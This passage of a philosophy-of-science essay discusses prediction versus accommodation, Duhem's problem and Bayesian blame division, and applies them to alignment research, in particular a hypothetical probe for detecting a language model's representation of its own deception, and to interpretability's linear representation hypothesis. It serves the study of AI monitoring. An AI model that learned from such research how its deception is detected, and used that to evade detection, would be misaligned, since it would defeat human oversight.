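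The effect is smaller but still noticeable with more ordinary numbers. Suppose we give a research group a 10% chance of having a reliable method, and the group correctly predicts three results, each of which a guesser had an even chance of getting right. The chance that the method is reliable rises from 10% to 47%, and the chance that the group's next such prediction is right rises from 55% to 74%. If the group had instead explained the same three results afterwards, the chance that its next prediction is right would still be 55%.

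Maher stresses that a prediction does not always count for more than an explanation after the fact. If we already know that a method is reliable, or that it is guesswork, we learn nothing more about it from a successful prediction.

Maher also thinks that chemists reasoned this way about Mendeleev's periodic table. In 1871 Mendeleev described three elements that nobody had yet found, and chemists were sceptical. After two of the three turned up much as he had described them, chemists came to expect the third. Maher argues that adding two elements to the 62 already in the table could not explain this change unless chemists were giving extra credit for prediction. Other historians and philosophers doubt that they were, and Douglas and Magnus think it remains unclear, since the table also made sense of many facts that chemists already knew.

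In a 2003 paper the philosopher Roger White compared the theorist to an archer. If her theory fits facts she didn't design it to fit, that is evidence that her methods are well aimed at the truth, because a theory designed to fit the facts would have fitted them however bad her aim was. White thinks that knowing whether she designed it to fit is useful even to people who have seen all the evidence, because nobody knows exactly how reliable their own instruments and reasoning are.

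Some people without philosophical training reason in much the same way. Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, told 101 people about two doctors. One correctly predicted which of 20 routine tests would come back positive, while the other made a different diagnosis after seeing the results. On average, participants rated the first doctor as more reliable. Their estimates of how likely each diagnosis was differed less, and that difference was only borderline significant. In written explanations of those estimates, 59 of the 101 favoured neither doctor.

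### What can go wrong when someone fits a theory to known results?

The philosopher Peter Lipton worried that someone who has to explain an awkward result may fudge, bending the theory or the assumptions around it in a way that nobody would otherwise have chosen. He thought that other scientists often cannot tell from the finished theory whether its author has fudged it, because the support that evidence gives to a complicated theory is "translucent, not transparent". He did not have this worry about simple generalisations, such as the claim that all sparrows use a certain courtship song. Syrjänen objects that Lipton gives no evidence that fudging fools scientists.

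Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify a more specific danger. Measurements always contain some random error, so a curve that passes through every point on a graph has fitted the errors as well as the pattern. It will do badly on the next set of points. Statisticians call this overfitting. One way to guard against it is the Akaike Information Criterion, which scores a type of curve as

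log P(data | best-fitting curve of that type) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of quantities that one can adjust to improve the fit. An extra adjustable quantity has to improve the fit by enough to pay for itself.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. Which theory we should expect to do better on further data depends on what we know. If they arrive at the same theory, it will do equally well whoever built it. If we can work out both theories' scores, we should go by the scores. If we know only that each scientist fitted her data exactly, Penny's theory is safer, because she cannot have overfitted data she did not have. If we know nothing about their methods, Penny's success is some evidence that she avoided overfitting. But if both guarded against overfitting,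 Annie's theory is likely to do better, because she used more data.

Neural networks are prone to the same fault. Douglas and Magnus cite the philosopher Paul Churchland's example of a network that learns to tell rocks from mines by sonar. If the network has too much internal structure, it can memorise its training examples and then fail on new ones. Douglas and Magnus also argue that predictions remain useful even where the Akaike criterion is available, because the criterion relies on assumptions that may not hold.

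Worrall is concerned with which part of a theory the evidence supports. A theory's core usually leaves some quantities open, called free parameters. For example, the idea that light is a wave does not fix the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists calculate it from the light and dark bands that sodium light makes after passing through two slits. On Worrall's view, the bands support the theory with that wavelength only if there is already independent reason to think that light is a wave, and the bands do not provide that reason themselves.

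Asaph Hall's law of gravity is a clear case of this. He used Mercury's orbit to work out which exponent he needed, but the orbit was no reason to think that the exponent was anything other than 2. Worrall's own extreme example is Philip Gosse, who reconciled fossils with a recent creation by supposing that God created the Earth with the fossils already in it.

Results that follow from the core without any such adjustment do support it, and so do further predictions of the adjusted theory. Worrall therefore counts the discovery of Neptune in favour of Newton's theory as a whole. He thinks a result's support for a theory depends on whether the theorist needed the result to fix a parameter, not on timing. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), he argues that Maher never identifies any scientifically significant way in which timing counts.

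Worrall's rule seems slightly too strict. Gerhard Schurz has pointed out that the wave theory allows only certain results in the experiments physicists use to measure wavelength, so the theory could have failed there whatever wavelength they chose. The bands were among those results, which gives the core some support. On Schurz's account, the core gets some support unless the theorist could have adjusted the parameters to fit any result.

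Deborah Mayo gives a more general answer. A test of a hypothesis is *severe* to the extent that the hypothesis would be likely to fail if it were false. If I predict that I will see a red car on a busy road in the next few hours, the test is not severe, because I would almost certainly be right even if my theory of traffic were false.

Mayo thinks we should care about how severely a hypothesis has been tested, not whether its predictions were novel. Suppose a teacher calculates the average of a class's exam scores. Her hypothesis about the average comes entirely from the data, but it could hardly have fitted the data if it were false. By contrast, Mayo describes a study that compared many features of children's upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance. If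 a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If the researcher then picks the hypothesis with the best result, that hypothesis has not passed a severe test.

### Can known results support a theory just as well?

John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientists gave them so much weight. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He suggested that people believe in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for proposing it. That reason and the data together make a stronger case than the data alone, whichever came first.

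Colin Howson turned this into an argument about probability, in which two general theories start out equally probable. One implies a certain result outright, while the other implies it only when some parameter has a particular value. The second theory with that value specified is less probable than the second theory with the value left open, so it is also less probable than the first theory. It may remain less probable after the result comes in, and the explanation doesn't depend on timing.

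Howson also gave a counterexample to the claim that evidence never supports a theory built to fit it. An urn contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back before drawing the next, gets 300 black ones, and concludes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The draws that suggested this hypothesis also strongly support it.

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out another odd consequence of that claim. Suppose a theory has correctly predicted 100 results, and its author then modifies it to fit one more while keeping the other 100. None of the 101 results would support the new version, because the author designed it to fit them all, but the old version would still have the support of 100 even though it fits fewer results.

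Marc Lange changed the coin in Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. One person predicts them all and another only watches, and both expect the pattern to continue. We now trust the two about equally, even though one predicted the results and the other accommodated them. Lange concludes that we distrusted the watcher in the original case because his 100 results looked like an arbitrary list, in which getting the first 99 right was no guide to the last. The predictor's success suggested that some hidden pattern connected the results on her list. Worrall replies that whether a list looks arbitrary depends on what theory one has. A table of the positions of Mars looks arbitrary to anyone who does not know Kepler's laws.

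Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction. Scientists who have made a public prediction have a motive to fake or massage the data so that the prediction comes true. They lack that motive when they build a theory to fit data they already have, so the data are more likely to be sound. He gives the example of climate scientists who tune their models to fit existing records, and he defends this tuning as a legitimate source of support for the models.

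The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Few philosophers now think that known results count for nothing, or that predicting a result before it is known has value in itself. Most who still favour prediction treat it as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting. White calls this modest view uncontroversial, and some critics of prediction accept versions of it. If it is right, a successful prediction becomes less useful the more we can check those other things directly. Douglas and Magnus reply that working scientists can never check everything, which seems right, and that a successful prediction can reassure them on several points at once. Syrjänen thinks that even then the advantage is usually small, and that collecting more data will often outweigh it.

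### What if the authors tuned the method until it passed?

Suppose the researchers go back to the 500 answers on which their probe did worse than the baseline. They train a probe on each of the model's 60 layers and find that the one on layer 47 is right 79% of the time, four percentage points better than the baseline. They publish this result as a rebuttal.

If all 60 probes had a true accuracy of 75% and made their mistakes independently, the best of them would typically score about 79% on 500 answers by luck alone. Probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, so in practice the best score from luck would be somewhat lower. Even so, some layer had a good chance of passing whether or not any probe was truly better than the baseline, so the test was not severe. In Worrall's terms, the layer is a free parameter. The result suggests which layer to read if models do represent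 their own deception in a readable form, but it is very weak evidence that they do.

If the score were 95%, though, luck in a search through 60 layers would not explain it, so the old answers would be good evidence that layer 47 contains something useful, much as the draws from Howson's urn are good evidence about the tickets. Tuning alone is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a rebuttal. Readers need to know how many versions the authors tried and how well the best of them would have done by chance. The authors should also have put as much work into tuning the baseline as into tuning the method.

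The simplest remedy is to fix the probe at layer 47 and run it once on answers that nobody used in choosing it. These can come from a collection that another laboratory published three years ago, as long as the authors did not use it, because the test depends on use-novelty rather than the date. If the probe fails and the authors adjust it and try again on the same collection, that collection becomes part of the tuning too.

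Readers usually have to take the authors' word that a prediction came before the evidence. Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly collects her evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then announces the same evidence as a prediction. Her paper would look exactly like an honest one, which is one reason to register predictions in advance.

A good score on more answers of the same kind would show that the result was not just overfitting to the first 500. It would be weaker evidence that the probe detects deception, because the probe might be picking up some other feature of those answers. Carrier proposes that a hypothesis should also explain at least one further, independent fact that its rival gets wrong or does not cover. Success on the French test, with a probe trained only on English, would be such a fact.

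## How should blame be divided between a method's central claim and the set-up that tested it?

Lakatos's test does not measure how far a failed prediction should lower our confidence in the central claim, or how far a successful rebuttal should restore it. Bayesian philosophers try to calculate both. They treat confidence in a hypothesis as a probability and use Bayes's theorem to work out how new evidence should change it.

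The arithmetic is easiest with odds. The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 and a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one more than themselves. For a theory T and a piece of evidence E, Bayes's theorem then becomes

new odds on T = old odds on T × P(E | T) / P(E | not T).

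Evidence that is twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false doubles the odds on the theory.

### The moon's acceleration

In the eighteenth century, astronomers found that the Moon seemed to be speeding up slightly in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory implied an acceleration of the right size, and astronomers counted this as a triumph for the theory. In the mid-nineteenth century, John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. With the mistake corrected, the theory's prediction no longer matched the observations.

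*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) describes this case as almost a controlled experiment, because the observations stayed the same and only the calculation changed. Astronomers had treated the match as striking evidence for Newton, but they treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment and blamed an auxiliary hypothesis, A, that nothing was changing the speed of the Earth's rotation enough to matter. They measured time by that rotation, so if tides gradually slow the Earth, each day gets longer, the Moon travels further in a day, and it appears to speed up.

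Dorling asked whether this lopsided reaction was reasonable. He guessed that, before the mismatch, a typical astronomer of the time would have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6. He also assumed that the truth of one had no bearing on the truth of the other. He then considered how likely the observed acceleration, E, was in each of four cases.

If T and A are both true, E cannot happen. If A is false, some poorly understood influence is changing the Earth's rotation, and E is about as likely on Newton's theory as on any other. If A is true and T is false, E happens only if the correct theory makes the Moon speed up without any such influence. Few rival theories did. Most had equations that work the same way forwards and backwards in time, which rules out a steady acceleration. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel produced one, but it was usually far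 too large. Dorling thought that a typical astronomer would have given theories of the right kind at most 2% of the probability he gave to all the rivals together, including those nobody had thought of yet.

| | Probability before | Relative chance of E | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

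The products add up to 0.4012. The theory's new probability is its share of that total, 0.36 / 0.4012, or about 0.897. The auxiliary's is 0.0012 / 0.4012, or about 0.003. The chances in the table are relative because Dorling first multiplied each by 1/20, his estimate of the chance of an acceleration of the right size and direction. He later noticed that this factor cancels, so the result doesn't depend on the precision of the measurement.

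The same calculation in odds makes it easier to see which inputs matter. Write *s* for the share of the rivals' probability that belongs to theories which explain E without giving up A. Then P(E | T) is proportional to P(not A), and P(E | not T) is proportional to *s* × P(A) + P(not A). Dividing both by P(not A) gives

new odds on T = old odds on T / (1 + *s* × old odds on A).

With Dorling's figures this is 9 / (1 + 0.02 × 1.5), or 8.74. The matching formula for the auxiliary is

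new odds on A = *s* × P(not T) × old odds on A,

which is 0.02 × 0.1 × 1.5, or 0.003.

### Why the rivals matter so much

The theory started with a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary with only 0.6. Dorling at first gave this difference much more weight in explaining why the theory survived, but he changed his mind after trying the other starting probabilities in the second and third rows below.

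| | T before | A before | Share *s* | T after | A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorling's main case | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2% | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| Auxiliary almost certain | 0.9 | 0.99 | 2% | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| Auxiliary more probable than theory | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2% | 0.56 | 0.067 |
| Rivals predict the result | 0.9 | 0.6 | 100% | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Rivals predict it, and the auxiliary is secure | 0.9 | 0.95 | 100% | 0.31 | 0.66 |

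In the third row, the auxiliary starts out much more probable than the theory but still takes nearly all the blame. A result counts against a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is false. When *s* is 2%, replacing Newton's theory hardly helps explain the Moon's acceleration, whereas giving up the auxiliary helps a great deal. Dorling concludes that the 2% is "crucially responsible" for how the blame is divided.

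In the last two rows every rival predicts the result. The formula for the theory then reduces to

new odds on T = old odds on T × P(not A),

so the theory's odds shrink to whatever fraction corresponds to the chance that the auxiliary was false. An auxiliary that started at 0.6 leaves the theory at 0.78. One that started at 0.95 leaves it at 0.31, even though the theory was as secure beforehand as Dorling took Newton's to be.

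Most disputes over alignment methods resemble these last two rows more than the case of the Moon. The obvious rival to the probe team's central claim is that the wording of an answer reveals as much as a simple classifier can read inside the model, so the simple baseline is enough. Anyone who believed that before the experiment would have predicted that the probe would not beat the baseline. The team therefore can't use the astronomers' example to justify carrying on as before.

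Dorling draws a similar contrast between physics and the social sciences. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, and they rose. Nearly every rival theory would have led people to expect a rise, so the failed prediction seriously damaged Marx's theory. Marx also could not easily blame an auxiliary assumption, such as that workers had little power to improve their lot, because he had needed to be almost certain of it to predict a revolution. Similarly, an alignment team cannot easily blame its labels for a method's failure if it described them as reliable when it used them to promote the method.

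A failed prediction can support the theory that produced it. The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. The predicted effect appeared, but its size was off by a factor of two, and nobody could find an error in the calculation or a disturbance that explained the difference. Physicists still took the result as strong support, because people who rejected the idea had no reason to expect any such effect. Suppose the odds against an unknown disturbance were 1,000 to 1, and the observed result had a 1 in 10,000 chance under rival theories. If the theory together with a disturbance made the result likely, the odds on the theory would still rise about tenfold. Similarly, a probe that beats the baseline by five points instead of the predicted ten has missed its target but may well have strengthened the central claim.

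### Strevens's formula

Michael Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argues that Dorling's solution begs the question against anyone who thinks there is no principled way to divide the blame. The solution requires the probability of the result if the theory is true and the auxiliary false, and its probability if one of the theory's rivals is true. Anyone who can supply these probabilities has already decided how the result bears on the theory by itself, which followers of Quine say nobody can do.

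Strevens therefore separates two effects. A result may count for or against a theory in all sorts of ways, but Duhem's problem concerns only the damage done by learning that the theory and its auxiliaries cannot all be true. Let *h* be the central claim and *a* the statement that all the auxiliaries hold. To isolate this damage, he asks how probable *h* is once we learn that *h* and *a* are not both true, and nothing else. Before the experiment, the probability that *h* was true and *a* false was P(*h*)(1 − P(*a* | *h*)). The probability that they were not both true was 1 − P(*a* | *h*)P(*h*). The new probability of *h*, which he writes Q(*h*), is the first divided by the second:

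Q(*h*) = P(*h*)(1 − P(*a* | *h*)) / (1 − P(*a* | *h*)P(*h*)).

Strevens's formula is much simpler in terms of odds. The new odds on *h* are the old odds multiplied by 1 − P(*a* | *h*), the chance that something was wrong with the set-up if the claim is true. When *h* and *a* are independent, this is Dorling's formula with *s* at 100%. For the Moon, it gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.78 rather than 0.897, because Strevens deliberately leaves out how poorly the rival theories predicted the result. His formula is therefore a poor guide to a result's total effect when the rivals also do badly. It should be a reasonable approximation for the lie-detecting probe, whose main rival predicted the failure.

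Suppose that before the experiment we gave the team's central claim a probability of 0.5 and the set-up a probability of 0.6 of being sound. The failed experiment then lowers the odds on the claim from 1 to 0.4, and its probability to 0.29. If we had instead given the set-up 0.95, both the odds and the probability would fall to about 0.05. The more confident we were in the set-up, the more the failure counts against the claim.

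Even a careful team could have a set-up with a figure of 0.6, because the experiment relied on four auxiliary assumptions, about the training, the layer, the labels and the comparison. If each had an independent 88% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true was 0.6. To reach 0.95, each would need a chance of nearly 99%. Also, a probe that is two or three points better than the baseline could easily score a point lower by chance on 500 answers. A team can raise the figure before the experiment by running a positive control, which checks that the set-up can detect an effect known to be there.

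Strevens then applies his formula to ad hoc auxiliaries, where a defender replaces *a* with a new assumption. On his account, whether this is reasonable depends on how probable the central claim was compared with the original auxiliary. If Newton's theory had a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, the failure raises the probability that the auxiliary is false from 0.4 to 0.87, so it makes sense to look for a replacement. If the probe's claim had a probability of 0.5 and the set-up 0.95, and the two were independent, the set-up still has a probability of 0.90 after the failure, so a defender who proposes a new auxiliary is probably trying to replace a correct one.

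Proposing the replacement also doesn't by itself make the central claim more probable. The figure of 0.29 already includes every way the set-up could have been at fault, even those nobody has mentioned. The first group of proponents names one of these when it replies that the team read the wrong layer. If a wrong layer accounted for a quarter of that 0.29, the probability that the claim is true and the layer was to blame would be only about 0.07.

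### What can a rebuttal earn back?

The claim can recover if the rebuttal leads to a prediction that is more likely to succeed if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the first group predicts that a probe on layer 50 will beat the baseline. We might give this a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true, since the group could still have chosen the wrong layer, and 0.2 if it is false, since the probe could win by luck or by picking up something other than deception. If the prediction succeeds, the odds on the claim rise from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 1.6, a probability of about 0.62. If it fails, they fall to 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.1, a probability of about 0.09.

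A rebuttal can gain more when its prediction would be more surprising if the claim were false. Every case in the table starts from 0.29.

| Prediction | Chance if claim true | Chance if claim false | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 50 beats the baseline | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| A probe trained on English catches lies in French | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Something likely either way | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
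| None | – | – | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The second group complains about the labels but predicts nothing, so it stays at 0.29 however plausible its complaint sounds. The group with the safe prediction gains only two points if that prediction succeeds.

Announcing a prediction does not raise the probability either. The layer 50 test has a 0.37 chance of success. Success would raise the probability from 0.29 to 0.62, and failure would lower it to 0.09. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is still 0.29, so the group has to run the test and risk the fall to have a chance of the rise. This agrees with Lakatos's test and adds an estimate of how much each confirmed prediction should raise the probability.

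A defender whose method failed a careful experiment also needs a more surprising success than one whose method failed a sloppy experiment. If the probability that the set-up was sound was 0.95, so that the failure lowered the claim's probability to 0.05, success on layer 50 would raise it only to 0.17, while success in French would raise it to 0.56.

All the inputs for the probe are illustrative. Nobody has measured the chance that a false claim of this kind would pass a test on layer 50, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 would lower the claim's probability after a success from 0.62 to 0.44. A useful starting point for judging whether the set-up was at fault would be how often people who blamed an experiment's set-up in the past turned out to be right.

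### Can people choose the numbers that suit them?

Deborah Mayo, who proposed judging tests by their severity, thinks this whole approach leaves Duhem's problem unsolved. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Mayo (1996) calls Dorling's calculation a "homework problem" because we know which answer the astronomers reached, and the exercise is to find probabilities that lead to it. Swapping the roles of the theory and the auxiliary throughout would give the opposite answer, a probability of 0.003 for the theory and 0.897 for the auxiliary. Bayes's theorem does not help us choose between the two sets of figures.

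She also objects to the figures themselves. Giving Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for all other theories combined, including those nobody has thought of. Other philosophers have advised leaving much more room for these unknown theories. Dorling also has to imagine what odds an astronomer would have given on the Moon's acceleration before anyone discovered it, because once the astronomer knows about it, its probability is 1 and it can no longer change his confidence in anything.

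Dorling can answer part of this. In the table of reruns, his conclusion survives large changes in the starting probabilities, and he reckons that it holds when the auxiliary's starting probability is anywhere from a little below 0.5 to about 0.99. Swapping the starting probabilities is not enough to reverse it (third row). To reach the opposite conclusion, a critic must also assume that the observed acceleration would follow from most rivals to Newton's theory but from hardly any of the ways the auxiliary could be false. Astronomers could argue about that assumption by studying tides and rival theories of gravity, so the choice of figures was not simply a matter of taste.

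The worry about unknown theories is harder to answer. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought it hopeless to estimate how likely a result is under theories that nobody has invented, because one would have to foresee the future of science. He proposed comparing two named theories instead, so that this quantity cancels out. We could compare the team's claim about the probe with the rival view that the baseline is enough. If we thought them equally probable beforehand and gave the set-up a 0.6 probability of being sound, the failure would make the rival 2.5 times as probable as the claim. This ratio doesn't give the probability of either view, but it may be all that someone choosing between a probe and a text classifier needs.

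A more serious objection is that the auxiliary's new probability in Dorling's example, 0.003, amounts to a confident finding that something was affecting the Earth's rotation, although nobody in the example has measured the tides. In Mayo's view, the mismatch showed at most that there was too little information to blame Newton's theory. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, adds that this way of reasoning makes it too easy to blame a true auxiliary. If Newton's theory had been false and one of the few theories in the 2% had been correct, astronomers would have seen the same acceleration, done the same calculation, and given a true auxiliary a probability of 0.003.

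Mayo would test the auxiliary separately, which doesn't require anyone to say how strongly they believe the central claim. She accepts Duhem's comparison of the physicist to a doctor, but points out that a doctor can test for strep throat without estimating the probability of every other illness. She also describes blocking a bad excuse by creating conditions in which the supposed fault has every chance to produce the awkward result. If the result does not appear, the excuse fails. For example, if a defender blames the probe's failure on having only 2,000 training examples, the team can train further probes on 500, 1,000 and 4,000. If accuracy is the same at every size, a shortage of examples was probably not the cause.

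Her historical example is the 1919 eclipse test of general relativity. One set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. He was known to favour Einstein, which made his critics more suspicious. The important evidence was a detailed analysis of the data that pointed to the mirror and that scientists on both sides could check.

Popper's followers have a similar answer, based on what Popper called corroboration, the credit a hypothesis gets for surviving serious tests. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that auxiliary hypotheses can earn this credit, just as theories can, and that scientists can use it to decide what to blame when a prediction fails. On this view, Bayesians have no advantage over Popperians in dealing with Duhem's problem.

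Mayo is right that an opinion about the set-up is no substitute for checking it. But her method often leaves the cause of a failure undecided, as she accepts, and someone who has to decide this month whether to rely on a probe can't always wait. The checks she recommends are also the best source for the probability that a Bayesian needs. A flat training curve makes one of the four auxiliaries more secure, which raises P(*a* | *h*), so the failure counts more against the claim. Two people can agree on that change even if one first gave the claim a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8. If both put P(*a* | *h*) at 0.6, the failure multiplies their odds on the claim by 0.4, and their probabilities fall to 0.09 and 0.62.

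Writing the figures down also makes it harder to choose them to fit a preferred conclusion. Suppose a defender gave the claim a probability of 0.5 before the experiment and still gives it 0.4 afterwards. Strevens's formula allows this only if the defender thought the set-up had a one in three chance of being sound. A critic could fairly ask why anyone would run an experiment they trusted so little. The best time to ask how likely the set-up is to be sound is before the result is known, when neither side can tell which answer will help it.

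The probability assigned to the central claim is easier to manipulate. Dorling admits that whether Newton's theory deserves 0.6 or 0.9 depends less on fact than on how broadly one defines the theory. Similarly, the claim that models represent their own deception in a form that some classifier can read is more probable than the claim that a simple classifier can read it, but it is also harder to test. A defender who starts with the narrow claim and moves to the broad one after the failure is defending a different claim.

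The same reasoning applies to people who keep believing a theory after seeing evidence against it. Gershman (2019) uses the work of Dorling and Strevens to argue that this can be reasonable, because the auxiliaries deserve some of the blame, though psychologists have commonly seen it as a flaw in human thinking. The auxiliaries' share of the blame depends on how doubtful they were beforehand, so the argument gives little support to a team that was sure of its set-up.

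Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos. He nevertheless defends Bayesianism as a progressive research programme because it keeps finding ways to deal with new problems about scientific reasoning. He concedes that it has trouble with theories nobody expected, since people cannot have assigned a probability to an idea they had not thought of. In his view, its practical use is to help scientists decide whether to continue with a programme. A scientist can estimate the chance that the programme will yield a model that explains the awkward evidence, lower that estimate after each failed attempt, and eventually abandon the programme.

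For example, a team might think there is a 50% chance that some simple probe can beat the baseline, and that each serious attempt would have a 30% chance of finding it if it exists. After five independent failures, the 50% should drop to 14%, and after ten, to 3%. Lakatos set no time limit, as Feyerabend complained, but this team can ask whether a 3% chance of a working probe justifies another attempt.

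## What is the hard core of an alignment agenda?

When a defender retreats from "a simple classifier can read a model's deception" to "some classifier can", they might be repairing an auxiliary hypothesis or dropping the central claim without saying so. To tell the difference, we need to know what claims the hard core contained. Lakatos could list Newton's core with nearly three centuries of hindsight. People who work on an alignment agenda, a research effort with a shared aim and approach, rarely publish such a list, and they might not agree on one.

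### How to find a hard core

Three questions help:

1. What have the agenda's proponents said it rests on, preferably before the result now in dispute?
2. When earlier experiments went against them, which claims did they keep and which did they change?
3. What result would make them give the agenda up?

The answers can conflict. Founding statements often make bolder claims than members rely on in their daily work, so the claims members kept after a failure are usually better evidence of the hard core than the ones they announced. A young agenda, however, may have no failures to learn from. Members can easily say what would change their minds, so an answer to the last question is most useful when it names an experiment that somebody could run.

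Another useful check is whether some competent person denies the proposed core. No experiment will refute "We can learn something by studying neural networks", but that claim doesn't distinguish one agenda from another.

### An example from neuroscience

Doerig, Sommers and colleagues did most of this exercise for their own field, which uses artificial neural networks to model the brain, in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022). They state its hard core as the claim that such networks are the best way to understand the brain's computations, representations and learning. Any particular model belongs to the protective belt. One example is the hypothesis that people see the way a convolutional network (a design suited to images) does.

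In their history of vision research, the field kept the same core while its models changed. An early model called HMAX responded to images much as some cells in the visual system do, but it could not recognise objects in ordinary photographs. Convolutional networks could, and their layers matched activity along the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Critics then pointed out that these networks needed millions of labelled pictures, misclassified specially altered images that people recognised correctly, and passed signals only forwards. Modellers added feedback connections, which improved the match with behaviour and with slower neural responses. They also found that networks trained without labels matched the brain about as well as those trained with them.

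The programme has also made predictions that came true. Researchers have used networks to design images that make chosen neurons fire faster than natural images do. Bao and colleagues used a network to arrange objects along a few dimensions, and found that the responses of cells in the visual cortex of macaques varied along the same dimensions. Some of these cells were in a region whose preferred stimuli nobody had been able to describe. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the field is "highly progressive" and that its failures help guide researchers to better models.

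They are judging their own field. They also report that networks which do better at their tasks no longer predict neural firing better, and that by one measure the agreement between networks and brains has been falling for years. They name no result that would make them abandon it. When critics object that brains manipulate symbols, they reply that a neural network can in principle implement any symbolic system. This is true, but it means that finding symbols in the brain could not count against the core. The only part of the core that evidence could still challenge is the word "best", because some other kind of model might explain more.

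### Features, circuits and universality

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network produces its answers by examining its internal parts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave it three founding claims:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature responds to some property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's head, and corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer.
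- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

The evidence for these claims was uneven. Olah and colleagues had seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In one test, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of the circuit, and the copy behaved much like the original. For universality, they had what they called anecdotal evidence, such as similar curve detectors in four networks.

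"Zoom In" says that if universality were false, it would not be "completely fatal" to circuits research, as it would be if the claim about features or the claim about circuits were false. Researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models. By the paper's own account, then, features and circuits belong to the hard core and universality to the protective belt. The paper does make a risky prediction about universality, though, that networks might reveal a visual feature unknown to biologists, who would then find it in brains.

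The first serious problem came from neurons such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers kept the claim about features but gave up the hope that each neuron would usually represent one. They proposed superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. They have since designed a series of sparse autoencoders to try to separate the features again.

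### The dispute over linear representation

After this change, the agenda depended much more on the claim that features are directions, now known as the linear representation hypothesis. In its best-known form, it says that a layer's activity is a sum

*x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + *x*₃*W*₃ + …,

where each *W* is the direction of one feature and each *x* is how strongly that feature is present.

An early test could easily have counted against the linear representation hypothesis. As Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes for telling black pieces from white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for telling "my" pieces from "your" pieces reached 99%. This defence changed the definition of the feature, but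 the new definition led to a prediction that could have failed, and the improvement was too large to be luck.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found a harder case. They grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders and looked at the shape each group formed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months. A circle suits days because Sunday is next to Monday, and a straight line would put them at opposite ends.

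To check whether a circle is just two ordinary features side by side, Engels and colleagues required that a truly two-dimensional feature not split into two parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. The circles scored well on approximate versions of both tests. Engels and colleagues also altered the circles inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found evidence that these models use the circles to add days and months.

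Chris Olah replied to an early version of the paper in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He said the earlier definition had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. To behave linearly, features must combine by addition, and scaling a feature up must make it stronger without changing its meaning. He was willing to give up the first claim, and thought most interpretability work could adapt with little change. But if features did not behave linearly, he said, it would be "back to the drawing board". Engels and colleagues agreed that their circles are linear in this sense. In their version of the sum, each *x* can be a list of two or more numbers.

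This exchange is unusually helpful for finding a hard core because it shows what a leading proponent kept and what would make him start again. The restatement also changed more than the hypothesis's wording, since it requires that moving around a multi-dimensional feature changes its meaning and moving outwards changes only its strength. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as something like a cone, with strength as the distance from the centre, which fits this requirement. But those circles prompted the restatement, so the fit is weak support at best.

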